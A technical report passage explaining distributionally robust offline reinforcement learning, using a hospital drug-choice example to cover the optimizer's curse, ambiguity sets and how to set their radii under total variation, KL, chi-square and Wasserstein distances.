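# Confidence sets around an empirical distribution in offline reinforcement learning and imitation learning

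## Learning from a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning means learning how to act from a fixed record of past decisions and their outcomes, without being able to test anything before the result goes into use. A hospital faces this problem when it tries to derive better treatment rules from old patient files, as does a company with logs from a retired recommendation system. Any finite record gives a somewhat inaccurate picture of the process that produced it. Distributionally robust methods account for this error by constructing a set of probability distributions around the observed one, large enough that it probably contains the true distribution, and then choosing the behaviour that performs best under the worst distribution in the set. Researchers first developed the idea in operations research and have since applied it to reinforcement learning, imitation learning and the training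 of language models on human preferences.

### States, actions and values

Suppose a hospital treats one chronic illness and sees each patient once a week. The patient's condition, either mild or severe, is the *state*, and the drug the doctor prescribes is the *action*. The *reward* scores the patient's condition each week, with 1 for mild and 0 for severe. The *transition kernel* $P$ gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. The states, actions, rewards and transition kernel, together with a starting distribution, make up a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action. Real patients fit that assumption poorly, and Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*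 that medicine may call for a version in which the doctor sees only symptoms and test results, but the simple version is enough here.

The *value* of a policy is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\Big].$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward $t$ weeks away counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one today.

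The hospital does not know $P$ and has to estimate it by counting. Suppose its files hold 40 weeks in which a severe patient took drug A, and 24 of those patients were mild a week later. The *empirical distribution* gives each observed sample equal weight, so the empirical kernel puts the chance of improvement at 24/40, or 0.6. Suppose also that mild patients stay mild with probability 0.9 on any drug. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the values of always prescribing A satisfy

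$$v(\text{mild})=1+0.9\,[0.9\,v(\text{mild})+0.1\,v(\text{severe})],$$
$$v(\text{severe})=0.9\,[0.6\,v(\text{mild})+0.4\,v(\text{severe})],$$

which gives 8.77 for a patient who starts mild and 7.40 for one who starts severe. A patient who stayed mild for ever would score 10.

One more quantity comes up constantly. The *occupancy distribution* of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends in each state and action:

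$$d^{\pi}(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\big[\Pr\nolimits_0(s,a)+\gamma\,\Pr\nolimits_1(s,a)+\gamma^2\,\Pr\nolimits_2(s,a)+\cdots\big].$$

Here $\Pr_t(s,a)$ is the probability that, $t$ weeks from the start, the patient is in state $s$ and the policy chooses action $a$. Some texts, including Grand-Clément's lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), omit the factor $1-\gamma$, so the shares add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ instead of 1. With the factor, the value of a policy is its average reward under the occupancy distribution, divided by $1-\gamma$. The severe patient on drug A spends a discounted 74% of the time in the mild state, which gives a value of $0.74/0.1 = 7.40$, as found above.

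### Offline reinforcement learning and imitation

The policy that produced the data is the *behaviour policy*. In the hospital, it is how the doctors usually prescribed. The learner often does not know this policy, and *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that there may have been several. The dataset is a list of transitions, each with a state, an action, a reward and a next state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner tries its new policy, observes the results and revises it. An offline learner cannot do this, and puts its policy into use only after training ends. Levine and colleagues think offline learning may be the only workable form of reinforcement learning for medicine, since no clinician would let a half-trained policy treat patients. Older papers call it "batch" reinforcement learning, and Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) call it "fixed-dataset policy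 optimization" in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*.

*Imitation learning* trains a policy to act like an expert from demonstrations, usually without any record of rewards. Its simplest form, *behavioural cloning*, uses supervised learning to fit $\pi(a\mid s)$, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. If the behaviour policy was already optimal, offline reinforcement learning reduces to imitation. Otherwise, imitation copies the policy's mistakes. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives two reasons why the learner may do better than the behaviour policy: it can pick out the good parts of a dataset of mixed quality, and good behaviour in one place may suggest good behaviour in another. Buckman and colleagues describe a case in which many random trajectories are added to a few expert ones. Imitation gets worse as the random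 data increase, while a cautious method that uses the rewards continues to behave much like the expert.

### Three gaps with one name

Writers on offline learning use "distribution shift" loosely. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2025) uses it both for the difference between the old policy's data and a new policy's, and for a transition kernel that changes over time. Writers often include ordinary estimation error as well. More data affects these three gaps quite differently.

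*Sampling error* is the gap between the empirical distribution and the true one that comes from having a limited number of records. The estimate of 0.6 for drug A comes from 40 patient-weeks and, if those are independent, has a standard error of about 0.08. If only four severe patients took drug B and three improved, the estimate for them would be 0.75, with a standard error of about 0.22. Sampling error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of records, so four times the data halves it, and it approaches zero as the dataset grows.

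Poor *data coverage* is a different problem, in which the kernel is unchanged but the new policy reaches states and actions that the dataset hardly includes. Some of this is unavoidable, since a policy that improves on the doctors must sometimes act differently from them. Behavioural cloning has this problem even when every label is correct, as shown by a bound that Levine and colleagues take from earlier work by Ross and others. Suppose the cloned policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states drawn from the training data and runs for $H$ steps. One early error can carry it into states the expert never visited, where nothing limits its error rate, and it may keep making mistakes until the end. The best general bound on the expected number of mistakes therefore grows as $H^2\epsilon$. If the expert instead labels the states that the *learned* policy visits, the bound grows only as $H\epsilon$.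 With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the first bound is about 100 mistakes, or one at every step, and the second is about one mistake in total. This kind of change in the states, while the correct action in each stays the same, is usually called *covariate shift*.

More records from the same doctors improve coverage only of treatments they sometimes gave to similar patients. If they prescribed drug B to one severe patient in a thousand, a large enough archive will contain many such cases, but if they never did, no archive of their records will contain any. The standard measure of coverage is the *concentrability coefficient*, the largest ratio of the target policy's occupancy to the data distribution. If severe patients on drug B make up 0.2% of the records and 20% of the new policy's time, the coefficient is at least 100. Steier (2025) writes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*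 that when the coefficient is infinite, consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions. The remedy is data from another source, which an offline learner by definition cannot collect.

*Deployment shift* is a difference between the environment that produced the data and the one where the policy is used. The illness may have changed, or the hospital may now serve older patients. More of the old records only give a more exact estimate of the old kernel. Li and colleagues observe that the usual methods for estimating a new policy's value from old data all assume the same kernel for both periods, and that the estimates can be badly off when the kernel changes. An ambiguity set can guard against deployment shift as well as sampling error, but the two call for different sizes, because accumulating records make it safe to shrink only a set meant for sampling error.

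### Why the best-looking policy disappoints

Sampling error makes some policies look too good and others too bad, and these errors don't cancel out when a learner picks the policy with the highest estimated value. Under the empirical kernel, prescribing drug B to severe patients has a value of 7.80 from the severe state, against 7.40 for A, so a learner that treats the empirical kernel as exact switches to B. If one fewer patient had improved on B, the estimate for B would have been 0.5 and its value 7.03, and the learner would have kept A.

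Now suppose that B's true improvement rate is 0.5. Out of every hundred hospitals with four records of B, about 31 would see three or four patients improve, and all of those would switch to B, the worse drug, expecting it to be better. Choosing the drug with the higher estimate therefore favors overestimates, because hospitals that underestimate B would keep prescribing A and their error would do no harm.

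*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name. If the value estimates are each unbiased and a decision maker chooses the alternative with the highest estimate, its true value will on average be lower than that estimate. In the paper's simplest case, three alternatives all have a true value of zero, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment, meaning the estimate minus the true value, is 0.85. The effect weakens when the true values differ, but more slowly than the paper first reported. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed a simulation error, which raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for alternatives one standard deviation apart. At that spacing, the decision maker picks the best alternative 73% of the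 time. The expected disappointment falls to 0.07 when the spacing is three standard deviations.

The effect does not require independent errors. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) considers $K$ treatments tested on the same sequence of patients, so their errors are correlated. The expected maximum still cannot fall below zero when every treatment has mean zero. Researchers in other fields found the same effect separately, and Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, list "error maximization", "optimization bias" and "overfitting" among its names.

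In reinforcement learning the alternatives are policies, and there are a great many of them. Two drugs and twenty states already allow over a million deterministic policies. Buckman and colleagues prove a bound that shows what this costs. Write $f(\pi)$ for the true value of a policy and $\hat f(\pi)$ for its estimate, with $\pi^{*}$ the best policy under $f$ and $\hat\pi$ the best under $\hat f$. Then

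$$f(\pi^{*})-f(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\inf_{\pi}\big\{[f(\pi^{*})-f(\pi)]+[f(\pi)-\hat f(\pi)]\big\}+\sup_{\pi}\big\{\hat f(\pi)-f(\pi)\big\}.$$

The infimum is small if at least one good policy escapes serious underestimation, whereas the supremum is small only if no policy is greatly overestimated. A dataset of excellent treatment decisions can meet the first condition but not the second, because it leaves the value of every other policy uncertain. Buckman and colleagues argue that real tasks will often come close to this worst case, because bad policies far outnumber good ones and most policies have little data behind them. This is a plausibility argument, not a theorem, but they can point to deep reinforcement learning benchmarks, where overestimation is common and tends to go with poor results. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*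 (2025) warns of medical treatments that look effective in limited data but are unproven or unsafe.

Even without a choice among policies, an unbiased estimate of the transition kernel also generally gives a biased estimate of a fixed policy's value, because value depends nonlinearly on the kernel. *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates* derives approximate formulas for this bias and for the variance, and checks them on the mailing and purchase histories of a mail-order firm's customers.

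Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy that adjusts each estimate in light of prior beliefs. Offline reinforcement learning has mostly used *pessimism* instead, valuing each policy by a low but plausible estimate of its return. Li and colleagues argue that, with a finite sample, only an evaluation method that errs on the low side can reduce the upward bias of the maximum.

### The robust problem

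Distributionally robust optimisation produces such low estimates in a systematic way. In its general form the problem is

$$\min_{x}\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(x,Z)\big],$$

where $x$ is the decision, $Z$ the uncertain quantity, $\ell$ the loss, and $\mathcal{P}$ the *ambiguity set*, the set of distributions the learner guards against. (Many papers on reinforcement learning call it an uncertainty set.) In this report's main case the set has the empirical distribution at its centre and contains every distribution within a certain distance, the *radius*. It helps to imagine an *adversary* who sees the decision and then picks the member of the set that is worst for it. For a Markov decision process the decision is a policy, the members of the set are transition kernels, and the problem becomes $\max_{\pi}\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi,P)$.

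The guarantee follows directly from *containment*, the event that the true kernel lies in the set. Under containment, the true value of any policy is at least its worst value over the set, because the true kernel is one of those the adversary could have picked. This bound holds for all policies at once, so it still holds for the one the learner chooses. The worst-case value of the chosen policy is a *certificate*, a lower bound on its true performance that holds with at least the probability of containment. Grand-Clément sets the proof as an exercise.

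In the hospital example, the adversary can lower the chance of improvement by up to 0.1 for drug A and by up to 0.3 for drug B, which has far fewer records. These radii are only illustrative; choosing them properly takes some statistics. At worst, A helps with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.45, and the values from the severe state drop to 7.03 and 6.81. The robust learner therefore stays with A, with a certificate of 7.03. This choice may be wrong. If B really helps with probability 0.75, the patients lose 0.4 in value, and the learner cannot detect the mistake from these files. Wider radii would make the set more likely to contain the true kernel but the certificate less informative, and a set containing every kernel would certify almost nothing.

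### Where the idea came from

Kuhn and colleagues trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied a seller who must order stock before demand is known and who knows only the mean and variance of that demand. For decades most work used sets of all distributions that share certain moments, such as the mean and variance. Interest grew quickly in the 2000s, and Delage and Ye's 2010 paper is among the best known of that period. But very different distributions can have the same mean and variance, so these sets keep implausible distributions that plentiful data could rule out. In 2013 Ben-Tal and colleagues, followed by Wang, Glynn and Ye in 2016, turned to sets of all distributions within some radius of a reference distribution, typically the empirical one. The radius can shrink as data accumulate. The first versions needed a finite list of possible outcomes. Around 2018 Mohajerin Esfahani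 and Kuhn, among others, extended the method to continuous quantities, using distances based on how much probability must be moved and how far.

Robust Markov decision processes have a partly separate history. Satia and Lave published the first paper in 1973, and in 1997 Givan, Leach and Dean studied processes in which each transition probability lies in a given interval. Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui introduced the model in common use today in 2005. It uses *rectangular* sets, in which the adversary chooses transition probabilities separately for each state and action, so the learner can solve the problem one state at a time with a robust Bellman equation. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem loosened this restriction in 2013 so that the adversary chooses once per state. Without such structure, even finding the worst-case value of a single policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément proves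 this by reduction from the problem of deciding whether a graph has a round trip that visits every point exactly once, which was already known to be hard. Recent work combines the two lines of research. Li and colleagues build their set around the empirical distribution of states, actions and next states along one recorded trajectory. Their set is not rectangular, which makes the computation harder, but it gives the least conservative estimate that their statistical guarantee allows.

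## Choosing a distance and a radius from the data

The hospital example used radii of 0.1 and 0.3 only for illustration. For a certificate to hold with a stated probability, the learner must calculate the radius from the number of records, and the result depends on how it measures the distance between two distributions.

### From samples to a set

Suppose the dataset consists of $n$ independent samples from an unknown distribution $P$, and write $\hat P_n$ for the empirical distribution. The learner picks a distance $d$ and looks up a *concentration bound*, a theorem that limits how often the empirical distribution lands far from the true one:

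$$\Pr\big[d(\hat P_n,P)\ge\rho\big]\;\le\;g(n,\rho).$$

The bound must hold for every $P$ in some broad class, because the learner does not know $P$. After choosing a failure probability $\delta$, often 0.05, the learner sets $g(n,\rho)=\delta$ and solves for the radius $\rho$. The ambiguity set $\{Q: d(\hat P_n,Q)\le\rho\}$ then contains $P$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

This probability describes the procedure. If many hospitals each drew their own files from the same process, on average at least 95% of them would get a set that contains the true distribution, but no hospital could tell whether its own set did. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, interpret the set as all the distributions that a statistical test would not reject, given the samples. The calculation accounts only for sampling error,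 so a radius for deployment shift has to be chosen another way.

### Four distances

For a severe patient on drug A, the empirical distribution $P$ gives probability 0.6 to mild and 0.4 to severe, while a candidate $Q$ gives 0.5 to each.

The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one event. With finitely many outcomes it equals half the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences:

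$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i|p_i-q_i|=\tfrac12\,\lVert P-Q\rVert_1 .$$

In the example it is 0.1.

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Here it is 0.0201, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives nearly the same value, 0.0204. But the two orders behave very differently when one distribution gives an outcome probability zero.

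The *chi-square divergence* divides each squared difference by the probability under $Q$:

$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i\frac{(p_i-q_i)^2}{q_i}.$$

It comes to 0.04 in the example. For distributions that lie close together it is about twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The *Wasserstein distance* is the least cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving probability, where the cost is the amount moved times the distance it travels:

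$$W_1(P,Q)=\inf_{\Lambda}\int\lVert x-y\rVert\,\Lambda(dx,dy).$$

Each $\Lambda$ is a transport plan, a joint distribution with marginals $P$ and $Q$. If $Q$ differs from $P$ only in that a tenth of the patients have blood pressure 20 points higher, the distance is 2 points. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe the distance as the effort of reshaping one pile of dirt into another. They also use a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein to show why it suits decision problems. If a loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, its averages under $P$ and $Q$ differ by at most $L$ times the Wasserstein distance between them.

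Total variation and the two divergences ignore how far apart outcomes are. Under these measures, a reading of 141 is as different from 140 as a reading of 200 is. This does not matter for unordered categories, and if every pair of categories is one unit apart, the Wasserstein distance equals total variation.

### Radii for finitely many outcomes

Weissman and colleagues proved the standard bound for the L1 distance in 2003, and Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*, restate it. A slightly weaker form has a short proof. The L1 distance reaches $\rho$ exactly when some event is at least $\rho/2$ more frequent in the data than it should be. With $k$ possible outcomes there are $2^k$ events, and two of them, the empty event and the certain one, can never be wrong. For any single event, Hoeffding's inequality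 for averages of independent bounded quantities limits the probability of such an excess to $\exp(-2n(\rho/2)^2)=\exp(-n\rho^2/2)$. By the *union bound*, the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their probabilities. Therefore

$$\Pr\big[\lVert\hat P_n-P\rVert_1\ge\rho\big]\;\le\;(2^k-2)\,e^{-n\rho^2/2}.$$

The full version has a larger exponent when every event is either rare or nearly certain. If one outcome has probability 0.95, for example, the radius shrinks by about 22%. But the learner does not know the true probabilities, so it normally uses the worst case.

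A transition kernel consists of many distributions, one for each state and action. With $S$ states and $A$ actions there are $SA$ of them, and containment requires all of them to lie within their radii at once. A second union bound takes care of this by allowing each pair a failure probability of $\delta/(SA)$. Rounding $2^S-2$ up to $2^S$ and solving $SA\,2^S e^{-n\rho^2/2}=\delta$ gives

$$\lVert \hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)-P(\cdot\mid s,a)\rVert_1\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2}{n(s,a)}\log\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}}\,,$$

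where $n(s,a)$ is the number of records for that state and action. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, use this radius for robust Markov decision processes. They assume nothing about the policy that produced the data, only that each recorded next state came from the true kernel.

Suppose the hospital adds death as a third state, so that $S=3$ and $A=2$, and sets $\delta=0.05$. The logarithm is then $\log 960\approx 6.87$. The last column below shows the result of applying the total variation radius to a state whose estimated probability is 0.6.

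| Records per state and action | L1 radius | Total variation radius | Range around 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.34 to 0.86 |
| 500 | 0.17 | 0.083 | 0.52 to 0.68 |
| 5,000 | 0.052 | 0.026 | 0.57 to 0.63 |

A hundred times as much data cuts the radius by a factor of ten. Raising the confidence level by lowering $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.0005 widens it by only 29%.

In the original two-state example, with 40 records of drug A, four of drug B and no other unknown distributions, the same method gives total variation radii of 0.25 and 0.80, much larger than the illustrative radii. In the worst case, A helps with probability 0.35 and B never helps. The learner still chooses A, but its certificate for a severe patient drops from 7.03 to about 6.2.

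More states require much more data, because the factor $2^S$ makes the squared radius grow roughly in proportion to $S$. With 100 states and two actions, keeping the radius fixed takes about 11 times as many records for each state-action pair as with three states. There are also 33 times as many pairs, so the whole dataset must be nearly 380 times as large. The formula applies only to a finite list of states. Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer study distributions that may have infinitely many outcomes and note that, without further assumptions, no total variation bound can hold for all of them. The best available bounds depend on the observed data.

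These radii are conservative. Petrik and Russell tested them on a problem with five possible next states, simulating 200 datasets of each size. The certificate never exceeded the true value, although a 95% guarantee allows it to do so in 5% of datasets. Part of the slack comes from adding up failure probabilities as if the failures never overlapped. Part comes from requiring the set to contain the true distribution, which makes the estimates valid for all policies at once. A smaller set that doesn't meet this requirement can still certify the one policy the learner chooses.

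#### Radii for the two divergences

For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the classical result is the *method of types*, which counts the possible empirical distributions:

$$\Pr\big[D(\hat P_n\,\|\,P)\ge\rho\big]\;\le\;\binom{n+k-1}{k-1}e^{-n\rho}.$$

With three states, two actions and 500 records per pair, this bound gives a radius of 0.033. Mardia and colleagues derive a sharper bound, which gives 0.019, by reducing a problem with $k$ outcomes to one with $k-1$. As $n$ grows, $2nD(\hat P_n\|P)$ approaches a chi-square distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom, which would give a radius of about 0.0096, but this is an approximation with no guarantee at any particular $n$. Mardia and colleagues also note that when all outcomes are equally likely and there are at least 15 records per outcome, the divergence averages at least about $(k-1)/(2n)$, so even a better bound cannot make the radius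 small until the records well outnumber the states.

This radius shrinks like $1/n$, while the total variation radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, because the two distances are on different scales. By *Pinsker's inequality*, total variation is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, so a divergence of 0.019 allows a total variation distance of up to 0.098, slightly more than the 0.083 in the table.

The chi-square divergence $\chi^2(\hat P_n\|P)$ averages exactly $(k-1)/n$, or 0.004 in this example, but rare outcomes can make it much larger. If an outcome with true probability $p$ far below $1/n$ occurs once, that single record adds about $1/(n^2p)$ to the divergence. A radius that holds for every possible $P$ must cover such cases, so with 500 records it must be at least about 0.24, some sixty times the average.

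### Radii for continuous outcomes

Blood pressure, temperature and most laboratory results vary continuously, and for these the usual choice is the Wasserstein distance. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn take their bound from Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*. They need an assumption about the tails of the distribution, because a tiny probability of an enormous value can shift the Wasserstein distance a long way. The assumption is that, for some $a>1$,

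$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[\exp(\lVert Z\rVert^a)\big]<\infty .$$

Bounded data always satisfy it, and so do normal distributions, but the exponential distribution does not. Under this assumption, and for data with $m$ dimensions, where $m\neq 2$,

$$\Pr\big[W_1(\hat P_n,P)\ge\rho\big]\;\le\;\begin{cases}c_1\exp\!\big(-c_2\,n\,\rho^{\max\{m,2\}}\big)&\text{if }\rho\le1,\\[2pt] c_1\exp\!\big(-c_2\,n\,\rho^{a}\big)&\text{if }\rho>1.\end{cases}$$

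The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend only on $m$, $a$ and the size of the expectation above. A similar bound with a logarithmic correction covers $m=2$. Setting the first line equal to $\delta$ and solving gives the radius for $m>2$, once $n$ is at least $\log(c_1/\delta)/c_2$:

$$\rho_n(\delta)=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\delta)}{c_2\,n}\right)^{1/m}.$$

The radius shrinks like $n^{-1/m}$, so halving it requires $2^m$ times as much data. With ten measurements per patient ($m = 10$), that means 1,024 times as many patients.

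A better proof cannot remove this dependence on dimension. Fournier and Guillin explain why using a uniform distribution on a cube. Divide the cube into about $n$ equal cells, each with sides proportional to $n^{-1/m}$. With a probability that does not vanish as $n$ grows, half of the cells contain no sample, and a fixed share of the probability in each empty cell has to move a distance of order $n^{-1/m}$ to reach a sample. Even the best choice of $n$ points in place of the empirical distribution cannot beat this rate in general, according to a result cited by Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues.

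*Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance* (Fournier, 2022) gives explicit constants, which matter in practice, for the *average* distance. McDiarmid's inequality then gives a radius with a stated confidence, because it limits how far a quantity is likely to rise above its average when no single sample affects it much. *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution* (2012) applies the inequality to the L1 distance, and the same argument works for the Wasserstein distance. If the data lie in a cube with sides of length 1, and distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, changing one of the $n$ samples moves the Wasserstein distance by at most $1/n$. Adding $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the average therefore gives a radius that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 5,000 samples and $\delta=0.05$, the addition is only 0.017.

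| Dimensions | Fournier's bound on the average | Its value at $n=5{,}000$ | Radius at 95% confidence | Data needed to halve the average bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.42\,n^{-1/2}$ | 0.034 | 0.052 | 4 times |
| 3 | $3.72\,n^{-1/3}$ | 0.22 | 0.23 | 8 times |
| 9 | $1.82\,n^{-1/9}$ | 0.71 | 0.72 | 512 times |

Distributions on this cube are at most 1 apart, so a radius of 0.72 rules out very little. The confidence set even includes the distribution that places every patient at the centre of the cube, because no point in the cube is more than 0.5 from the centre.

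Rates on real data can be better than these figures. If ten measurements mostly move together, the patients lie close to a surface with fewer dimensions, and Fournier cites several papers that derive rates from that smaller dimension. Weed and Bach, in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures in Wasserstein*, found that the rate for a single distribution can also change radically as $n$ grows. Tightly clustered data might look like a few separate points at first, with their full dimension apparent only once there are enough samples to resolve the inside of each cluster. A learner that relies on a favourable early rate would have to know about the clusters.

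Heavy tails have the opposite effect. If the learner can assume only that moments up to some order $q>2$ are finite, Fournier and Guillin's bound gains a term close to $n(n\rho)^{-q}$, which falls as a power of the radius instead of exponentially. Where this term dominates and $q=3$, the radius must roughly double to make the failure probability ten times smaller. Hospital bills may well have heavy tails like this, since a few patients account for much of the total.

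Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn do not recommend using their own formula in practice. They consider the radius it gives larger than necessary, because the constants are loose and the formula does not depend on the particular samples drawn. They suggest choosing the radius by cross-validation or by resampling the data. This usually gives a smaller set, but there is then no proof that the set contains the true distribution.

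### Outcomes missing from the data

Suppose the hospital has 500 records of severe patients on drug A, and none of them died. A learner should still treat death as possible, because if the weekly death rate were 0.6%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no deaths in 500 records. The chosen distance determines whether the adversary can assign death a positive probability.

Most work with divergences uses the set $\{Q: D(Q\,\|\,\hat P_n)\le\rho\}$, with the empirical distribution as the second argument. If $Q$ gives any probability to an outcome that is not in the data, the ratio inside the logarithm has a zero denominator and the divergence is infinite. The set therefore contains only reweightings of the observed outcomes, as does a chi-square set with the empirical probabilities in the denominator. If the true death rate is 0.2%, 500 records contain no deaths about 37% of the time,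 and the true distribution is then outside the set however large the radius is.

Putting the empirical distribution first, as Mardia and colleagues' bound does, removes this restriction. An outcome with no records then contributes nothing to $D(\hat P_n\,\|\,Q)$ directly, but giving it probability $q$ takes that probability away from the observed outcomes, which makes the divergence at least $-\log(1-q)$. A radius of 0.019 therefore allows a death rate of up to 1.9% when no deaths were recorded. The total variation set for the same 500 records is much more pessimistic, allowing up to 8.3%, because total variation counts probability moved to a new outcome the same as probability moved to a familiar one.

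The problem is worse for continuous data, because a continuous distribution gives probability zero to every individual value, including the recorded ones. Its divergence from the empirical distribution is therefore infinite in either order, and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that a Kullback–Leibler ball around the samples contains a continuous true distribution with probability zero. Total variation fails as well. The event that a reading exactly matches one on file has probability one under the empirical distribution and zero under the true one, so the distance between them is 1, the maximum, however many patients the hospital has seen. Sorting the readings into fixed ranges makes these sets usable again, but the number of ranges multiplies with each additional type of measurement.

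A Wasserstein ball can contain a continuous true distribution, because moving probability from a recorded 140 to an unrecorded 140.3 adds very little to the Wasserstein distance. It can also contain distributions in which disasters absent from the data occur. In a ball of radius $\rho$, an event at distance $R$ from the samples can have probability up to $\rho/R$, so the worst-case distribution can give less probability to more extreme events. But someone must choose the distances between outcomes. There is no natural way to convert ten points of blood pressure into degrees of fever, and neither the data nor the theorems determine how far death is from a severe week.

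### When the samples are not independent

All of these bounds assume independent samples, but medical records contain repeated observations of the same patients from week to week. The consequences of violating this assumption depend on what the learner estimates.

When the empirical distribution estimates a transition kernel and the Markov assumption holds, most of the argument still applies. Each next state after a severe week on drug A is a fresh draw from the same distribution, regardless of what came before. However, the number of draws depends on earlier outcomes, because a drug that works leaves fewer severe weeks to record. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) address this problem for a learner that collects its own data by requiring the bound of Weissman and colleagues to hold at every possible count. In the three-state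 example, allowing for 10,000 possible counts adds $\log 10{,}000$ to the logarithm and widens the radius by about half. Ni and Lai give state–action pairs without any records an L1 radius of 2, which admits every distribution. Containment then holds trivially for treatments the doctors never used, but the certificate for a policy that relies on them is poor.

Estimating how often each state occurs over a long history is harder, because successive weeks resemble each other. If severe patients always receive drug A, the probability of being mild next week is 0.9 for a patient who is mild this week and 0.6 for one who is severe, a difference of 0.3. For a two-state chain, this difference multiplies the variance of the estimated share of mild weeks by about $1.3/0.7$, so 1,000 consecutive weeks from one patient give about as precise an estimate as 540 independent weeks. If the state changed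 more slowly and the difference were 0.9, the same 1,000 weeks would be equivalent to about 53 independent weeks.

Several Wasserstein bounds allow for this kind of dependence. Fournier and Guillin bound the average distance for Markov chains and for other sequences whose dependence fades with time, but leave the corresponding concentration bounds to later work. Dedecker and Merlevède's *Behavior of the Wasserstein distance between the empirical and the marginal distributions* bounds the average and higher moments of the distance under another condition of fading dependence. Boissard's *Simple bounds for convergence of empirical and occupation measures in 1-Wasserstein distance* (2011) gives deviation bounds that can be used to set a radius with a stated confidence. These bounds apply to contracting Markov chains, which are roughly those where the influence of the starting point shrinks at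 a steady rate, and the learner has to know or assume that rate. Li and colleagues instead derive the shape of the set itself from the probabilities of unusual trajectories.

None of this helps if the recorded state leaves out something that matters, such as a gene that makes some patients respond to drug A every time and others never. Each patient's weekly records then repeat the same information. If the 40 records of drug A came from ten such patients, four weeks each, the hospital would in effect have ten samples, and the correct radius would be twice the radius calculated from 40.

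## What the adversary does inside the set

For any fixed action, the adversary looks for the distribution $Q$ in the ambiguity set with the lowest average value:

$$\min_{Q\in\mathcal{P}}\;\sum_i q_i v_i .$$

Here $v_i$ is the value of next state $i$, and $q_i$ is the probability of that state under $Q$. For each of the four distances, this problem has either an explicit solution or a *dual*, an equivalent problem in which the learner searches over a single number. The solutions show what kind of error each distance guards against.

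Suppose the hospital now grades its patients as mild, severe or critical, and these states have known values of 10, 5 and 0. Of 500 severe patients on drug A, 50% were mild a week later, 30% were severe and 20% were critical, for an average value of 6.5. Of 50 severe patients on drug B, 70% were mild, 20% were severe and 10% were critical, for an average of 8. In a process with many steps, the values of the three states would depend on what the adversary does later.

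### Total variation

A total variation radius of $\rho$ lets the adversary move at most a share $\rho$ of the probability. Each unit moved does the most damage if it leaves the best outcome and lands on the worst. As long as the best outcome has probability of at least $\rho$, the worst case is therefore

$$\sum_i \hat p_i v_i-\rho\,(v_{\max}-v_{\min}).$$

With three states, two actions and 95% confidence, the radii calculated earlier are 0.083 for drug A's 500 records and 0.262 for drug B's 50. The adversary moves 8.3% of drug A's patients from mild to critical, which lowers the average to 5.67. It moves 26.2% of drug B's patients in the same way, which lowers the average to 5.38.

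If the radius is larger than the probability of the best outcome, the adversary removes all of that outcome's probability and then takes from the next best. At a radius of 0.6, it would take all the mild patients on drug A and a further 0.1 from the severe ones, leaving an average of 1. In general, according to Kuhn and colleagues, the worst-case average is $\rho$ times the worst possible outcome plus $1-\rho$ times the average of the worst $1-\rho$ share of the original distribution. In finance, the average of that worst share is a measure of risk called conditional value at risk.

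The dual expresses the same rule as a cap on good outcomes. In the form listed by *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2024), with the radius converted to total variation, it is

$$\max_{\alpha}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[\min(v,\alpha)\big]-\rho\,(\alpha-v_{\min})\Big\},$$

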